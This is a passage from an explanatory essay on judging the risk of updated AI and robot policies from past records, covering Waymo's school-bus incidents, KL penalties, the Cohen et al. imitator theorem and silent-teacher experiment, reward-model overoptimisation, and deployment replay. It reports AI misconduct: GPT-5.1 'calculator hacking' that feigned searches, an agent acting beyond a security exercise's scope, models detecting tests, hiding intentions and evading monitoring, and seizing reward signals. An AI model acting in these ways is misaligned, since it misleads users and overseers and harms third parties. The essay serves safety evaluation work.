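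The number of runs required is another obstacle for an owner who worries about rare accidents. With a 90% target and 95% confidence, the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use requires at least 150 runs per round. For the office robot's tolerance of 0.03%, it requires about 17 million. Cherenson and Panagou use a sharper formula that requires about 10,000, which is still a full year of trips for every update.

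### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's robotaxis had a reputation for extreme caution. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that they had begun to drive more like humans, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

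Anecdotes suggest that people adjust to the cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who takes advantage of the cars' caution. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Neither account shows how common such reactions are.

Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver, and reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers have. This is substantial evidence about the average crash rate of the software used on those miles, on the streets where it drove, but it doesn't isolate the risk of the assertive style. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Bindley gives no exact date for the change in style, so some of those miles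 may already reflect it.

The record also contained no sign of a problem with school buses that appeared soon afterward. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, cars that were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software had classified them as being in the way. Waymo states that this behavior appeared only with the August release. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after one incident, and considered it very likely that similar ones had happened before.

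The 100 million miles driven up to July could not show the effect of a release in August. Crash statistics would not have shown it anyway, because Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. As with the Ariane software, engineers had kept an old feature that caused problems only after something else changed.

Waymo's report does not name the more assertive style as a cause, and the incidents do not all have the same explanation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an Austin incident from January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

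Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. A week later, Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, asked the company about a letter that listed 19 incidents in Austin and requested that its cars stay off the road while students were being picked up or dropped off. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 9, 2026, and that most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA still has to determine what caused them and whether the update was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. But a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited, so this doesn't show that the violations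 have ended.

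## Applying these methods to language models

Developers of a language model face the robot owner's decision each time they train a new version. The reference policy is an earlier model, or one that has had little training beyond predicting text. The candidate policy is a model they have optimized further, usually by reinforcement learning, so that its answers receive more reward. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), or the whole response if we treat it as one decision.

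Language models avoid two of the office robot's problems. The developers can calculate the exact probability of any response under both models. And because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is never zero. But this full support provides little evidence about rare responses. A response that the reference model would give once in a billion conversations satisfies the formal condition, but is unlikely to appear in any log.

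### The penalty on average divergence

Developers commonly keep the candidate close to the reference model by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

maximize E[R(y)] − c × KL(candidate, reference)

Here y is a response, R its reward and c the strength of the penalty. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the candidate's own responses:

KL(candidate, reference) = Σ π_new(y) × log[π_new(y) / π_ref(y)]

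With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically.

The divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare behavior becomes far more common. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response in one conversation in a million and the candidate gives it in one in a hundred. The likelihood ratio for that response is 10,000, but if nothing else changes, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, so a limit on the divergence doesn't cap the ratio. A cap of 10 on the likelihood ratio, as in the clipping method described earlier, would have held the harmful response to one conversation in 100,000. It would also have limited the divergence to log 10, or 2.3 nats.

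A larger KL budget allows much worse behavior. If the reference model does something with probability p, a candidate that always does it can have a KL divergence of only log(1/p) nats from the reference model. Suppose the reference model fails in 3 of 10,000 conversations, the rate that the robot's year without failures could not rule out. A budget of 8.1 nats per conversation would then allow a candidate that fails every time.

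The exact solution of the penalized problem shows which behaviors will grow. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. They prove that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from π_best.

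On this interpretation, the penalty not only keeps the policy close to the original but also defines a particular target, and errors in the reward function carry over into that target. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the penalty coefficient c is 0.05, and the reward function overrates one bad response by 0.5. Under the formula, this error multiplies the response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the response started with a probability of one in a million, and every other response has a reward equal to its correct reward, its probability rises to about 2%.

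### When the reference model is itself an imitation

The penalty for departing from the reference model would be more reassuring if that model were known to be safe. Usually, though, the model has only learned to imitate the people whose behavior the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can stay close to the imitation and still behave unlike those people.

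Part of the problem is that divergence is not symmetric. Suppose a trusted person never reveals a password, and the imitator reveals it once in 1,000 times because it is uncertain what the person would do. Training makes the person's divergence from the imitator small, here 0.001 nats. A candidate identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes reveals the password and the person never does.

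Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, which treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Every program that describes the trusted person's behavior has a variant that adds an exception. For example, the variant might behave exactly like the person until 2030 and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs make the same predictions until 2030, so earlier data can't favor one over the other. The variant has less weight only because the exception requires extra code.

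The candidate can therefore wait for an event that has never happened before and then follow the twin. The theorem bounds the divergence this costs by the combined length of the code for

- recognizing the event
- computing the reward
- a number describing the reward to aim for and how well the imitator has predicted so far
- a fixed search procedure

If all this took 100 bits, the candidate could switch to nearly reward-maximizing behavior using at most about 69 nats. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent continues that behavior or how safely the trusted people behaved.

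More demonstrations help very little. They include some events that would otherwise have been unprecedented, so an exception that depends on an unprecedented event needs a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows in length more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

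Concluding that this is dangerous requires further assumptions. The agent must be clever enough to find the strategies with the highest reward, and those strategies must be harmful, for instance because taking control of the reward signal is the surest way to a permanently high reward. Someone who thinks the highest-reward behavior is merely useless, or that developers will notice and correct it, can accept the theorem without concluding that the agent is dangerous. The theorem also treats the agent's lifetime as one long episode with a single budget, whereas a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh.

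Cohen and colleagues prove that replacing the divergence penalty with a limit on *total variation distance*, another common measure, would be worse. This measure adds up the differences between the two policies' probabilities. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected reward, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The divergence penalty at least prevents the new policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

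### A teacher who says nothing

Since nobody can run the ideal imitator, Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The candidate played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model played the student. After each student reply, a smaller model rated how positive the reply was, and the candidate received that rating, between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

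They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the candidate found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the candidate from learning anything. So they built a hard limit into the network that capped the divergence over a whole conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

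With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The teacher switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these empty exchanges into the 256 tokens. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several silences, the reference model predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

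Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence. A total of 20 nats looks negligible as an average, at less than 0.08 nats per token over the whole transcript. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

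A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the candidate had moved further from real people than from the model that imitates them. This conclusion rests on their judgment of plausibility, since they did not count silent teachers in the training data, and internet text may contain broken transcripts that look like silence.

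The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are simple in general. The silence was also harmless. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes.

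### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This reference model keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose three explanations remain plausible. They give action A probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and action B probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it takes A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%. The remaining 30% is the probability that it asks a person what to do. If any plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the imitator does too, and a candidate with a finite divergence from the imitator can never take that action.

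If the set contains the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. A candidate within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, which isn't guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. The user can make the true explanation as likely to stay in the set as they want by dropping explanations less readily. The imitator then asks for help more often, although the theory shows that these requests must become rare over time.

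No one can calculate this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation that they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. One could train several models and take the lowest probability, but the models may all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying close to human behavior limits how far a system can surpass it. Even with the 10-nat limit, the guarantee is much weaker for things the trusted people do once in 20,000 times than for things they never do.

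### Reward models and harm models

Most rewards for language models come from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict how people compare or rate responses. They train a *harm model* in the same way to predict whether people would judge that a response breaks a rule. The responses that people rated came from the reference policy or something like it, and the candidate policy then searches for responses that score well.

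As in offline reinforcement learning, optimization favors responses that the learned model overrates, and a more capable candidate policy finds more of them. A harm model that accurately classifies a weak model's responses may still misclassify kinds of harm that the weak model could never produce.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). As Cohen and colleagues describe the experiment, it used a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that was very similar to it on the base policy's behavior. The researchers optimized the proxy, sometimes with a divergence penalty, and measured the amount of optimization by the divergence from the base policy. The real reward first rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. On a parabola, doubling the optimization that produces the peak erases the whole gain, and going further makes the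 candidate worse than the base policy. Early in training, while both rewards are still rising, a developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell that the real reward will later fall.

Errors of this kind still reach released products. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The behavior still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, two releases later in their study.

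An obvious fix is to have people rate the new model's responses after each round of training, then retrain the reward model on those labels before the next round. This corrects the reward model's errors on the model's current behavior, but the next round changes that behavior again, so it matters how large the change is. Suppose people check 10,000 responses and find no cases of a particular exploit. By the clean-year calculation, its rate is probably below 0.03%. If the next round caps the likelihood ratio of whole responses at 10, the rate can rise to at most 0.3%. At that rate, the next 10,000 labels would include about 30 cases, and the developers could correct the reward model before the exploit spread. If the next round instead has a divergence budget of 10 nats, the exploit can go from unseen to appearing in every response in that single round.

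Fresh labels also can't correct the labelers' own mistakes. A labeler who reads only the final answer sees a correct sum and a mention of a search, and has no reason to mark the answer down. When grading for misaligned actions, Williams and colleagues also gave their automated graders the model's written reasoning, but they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

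### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training teaches a constraint from examples, most of which are conversations. An *agent* is a model that can also run programs, edit files and send messages over the internet, so the same constraint has to cover new kinds of action. The office robot's constraint would also have to cover new kinds of action if the robot were given an arm.

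Refusing harmful requests does not prevent all harm, because an agent can take a harmful step that nobody asked for during a legitimate task. This happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a standard security exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

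Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. The result shows that a model with a perfect record of refusing harmful requests could still fail this way. The model had to judge where the permitted task ended, and a chatbot without tools rarely has to make that judgment when a mistake could affect someone else's computer. The rate doesn't measure how well refusals carry over from chat, because the testers wanted the model to attempt the exercise.

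Long tasks make small error rates matter more. Williams and colleagues say that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call had a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating a safety constraint, about 2% of tasks with 200 calls would contain at least one violation. Agents also face situations that rarely arise in chat. Williams and colleagues note, for example, that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior.

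Even within chat, performance on one set of requests is a poor guide to performance on another. OpenAI's safety reports include results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had previously led models to produce disallowed content. Williams and colleagues used these results to predict whether each kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. When the actual rate changed by at least half, the prediction was right in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. The prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they overrepresent situations where earlier models failed.

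Another difficulty is that models that reason before they answer may recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behavior came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Graders also judged that the suspicion had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in real use. A refusal rate measured under these conditions may describe only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

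### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues' own method avoids most of these signals by using real conversations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next response, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad responses is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the same graders check its real conversations to test the forecast.

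Unlike reweighting an old log, this requires no likelihood ratios, because the candidate chooses the action itself. A bad response harms no one, because nobody acts on it. However, the old model still determines the states, since each conversation up to that point contains that model's answers and users' reactions to them.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows how often replay predicted the rate more accurately than two simpler forecasts. One assumed no change from the previous model, and the other was based on Challenging Prompts, which cover only disallowed content.

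| Replay was more accurate than | All kinds of misbehavior | Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, replay was no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one, mainly because the two models behaved alike in many respects. Replay was more useful where behavior changed substantially, since the old model's record is a poor guide there. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

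The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to technical differences between the replay and the real product, which they say they have since addressed. Differences between old and new conversations mattered less, and without the technical problem the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also found that replay would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although this is only one example and the behavior was fairly common.

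Agents are harder to replay because a new model might run a different command from the old one, and the log doesn't contain the result. Running the command for real could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. A model trying to tell simulated work from real work then picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids. But the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as a much more capable one often would.

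Outsiders can try a weaker version of replay with public data. OpenAI tested this on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but cautioned that people may not have shared their more sensitive conversations and that usage has changed since the conversations were collected. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

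Replaying old conversations can miss rare events, just as the clean year of deliveries could. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterward. That doesn't help if the failure depends on a new capability that no old conversation calls for. They say their results are not evidence that the method withstands sudden changes in model capabilities. Users will also change what they ask for. Once a model can manage a whole project, people will give it projects, and last month's questions will no longer represent its work.

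### Low risk because of limited ability

Companies also use experience with earlier models to argue that a new one is safe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether the company's models might have severe hidden *misalignment*, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict with what their developers intend. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely. The other three concern models deliberately trained to be misaligned, the particular training methods used, and direct tests. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

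METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

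The reason for the low risk determines whether the conclusion applies to the next model. We can write the risk in a given situation as

chance of harm = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose a model would attempt sabotage in one of every 1,000 situations that offer the opportunity, and one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. The chance of harm in each such situation is one in 10 million, so the model's record will almost certainly be free of catastrophes. If its successor is equally inclined to attempt sabotage but succeeds one time in ten, the chance of harm is one in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

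The clean record can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds often but almost never tries. Ariane 4's record was clean for a reason similar to the second model's, since the rocket was too slow to trigger the error. Counting attempts would help to tell the two models apart, but only if monitoring catches them. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A more capable model may also be better at avoiding detection, so a low count of observed attempts becomes weaker evidence as models improve.

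Capabilities can change between one assessment and the next. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

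A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities can still support a release if the developers specify which abilities it depends on. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended this assessment to future models only within a specified scope. For a model outside such a scope, developers have to measure the relevant abilities again and find other support for any part of the argument that relied on limits the model no longer has.
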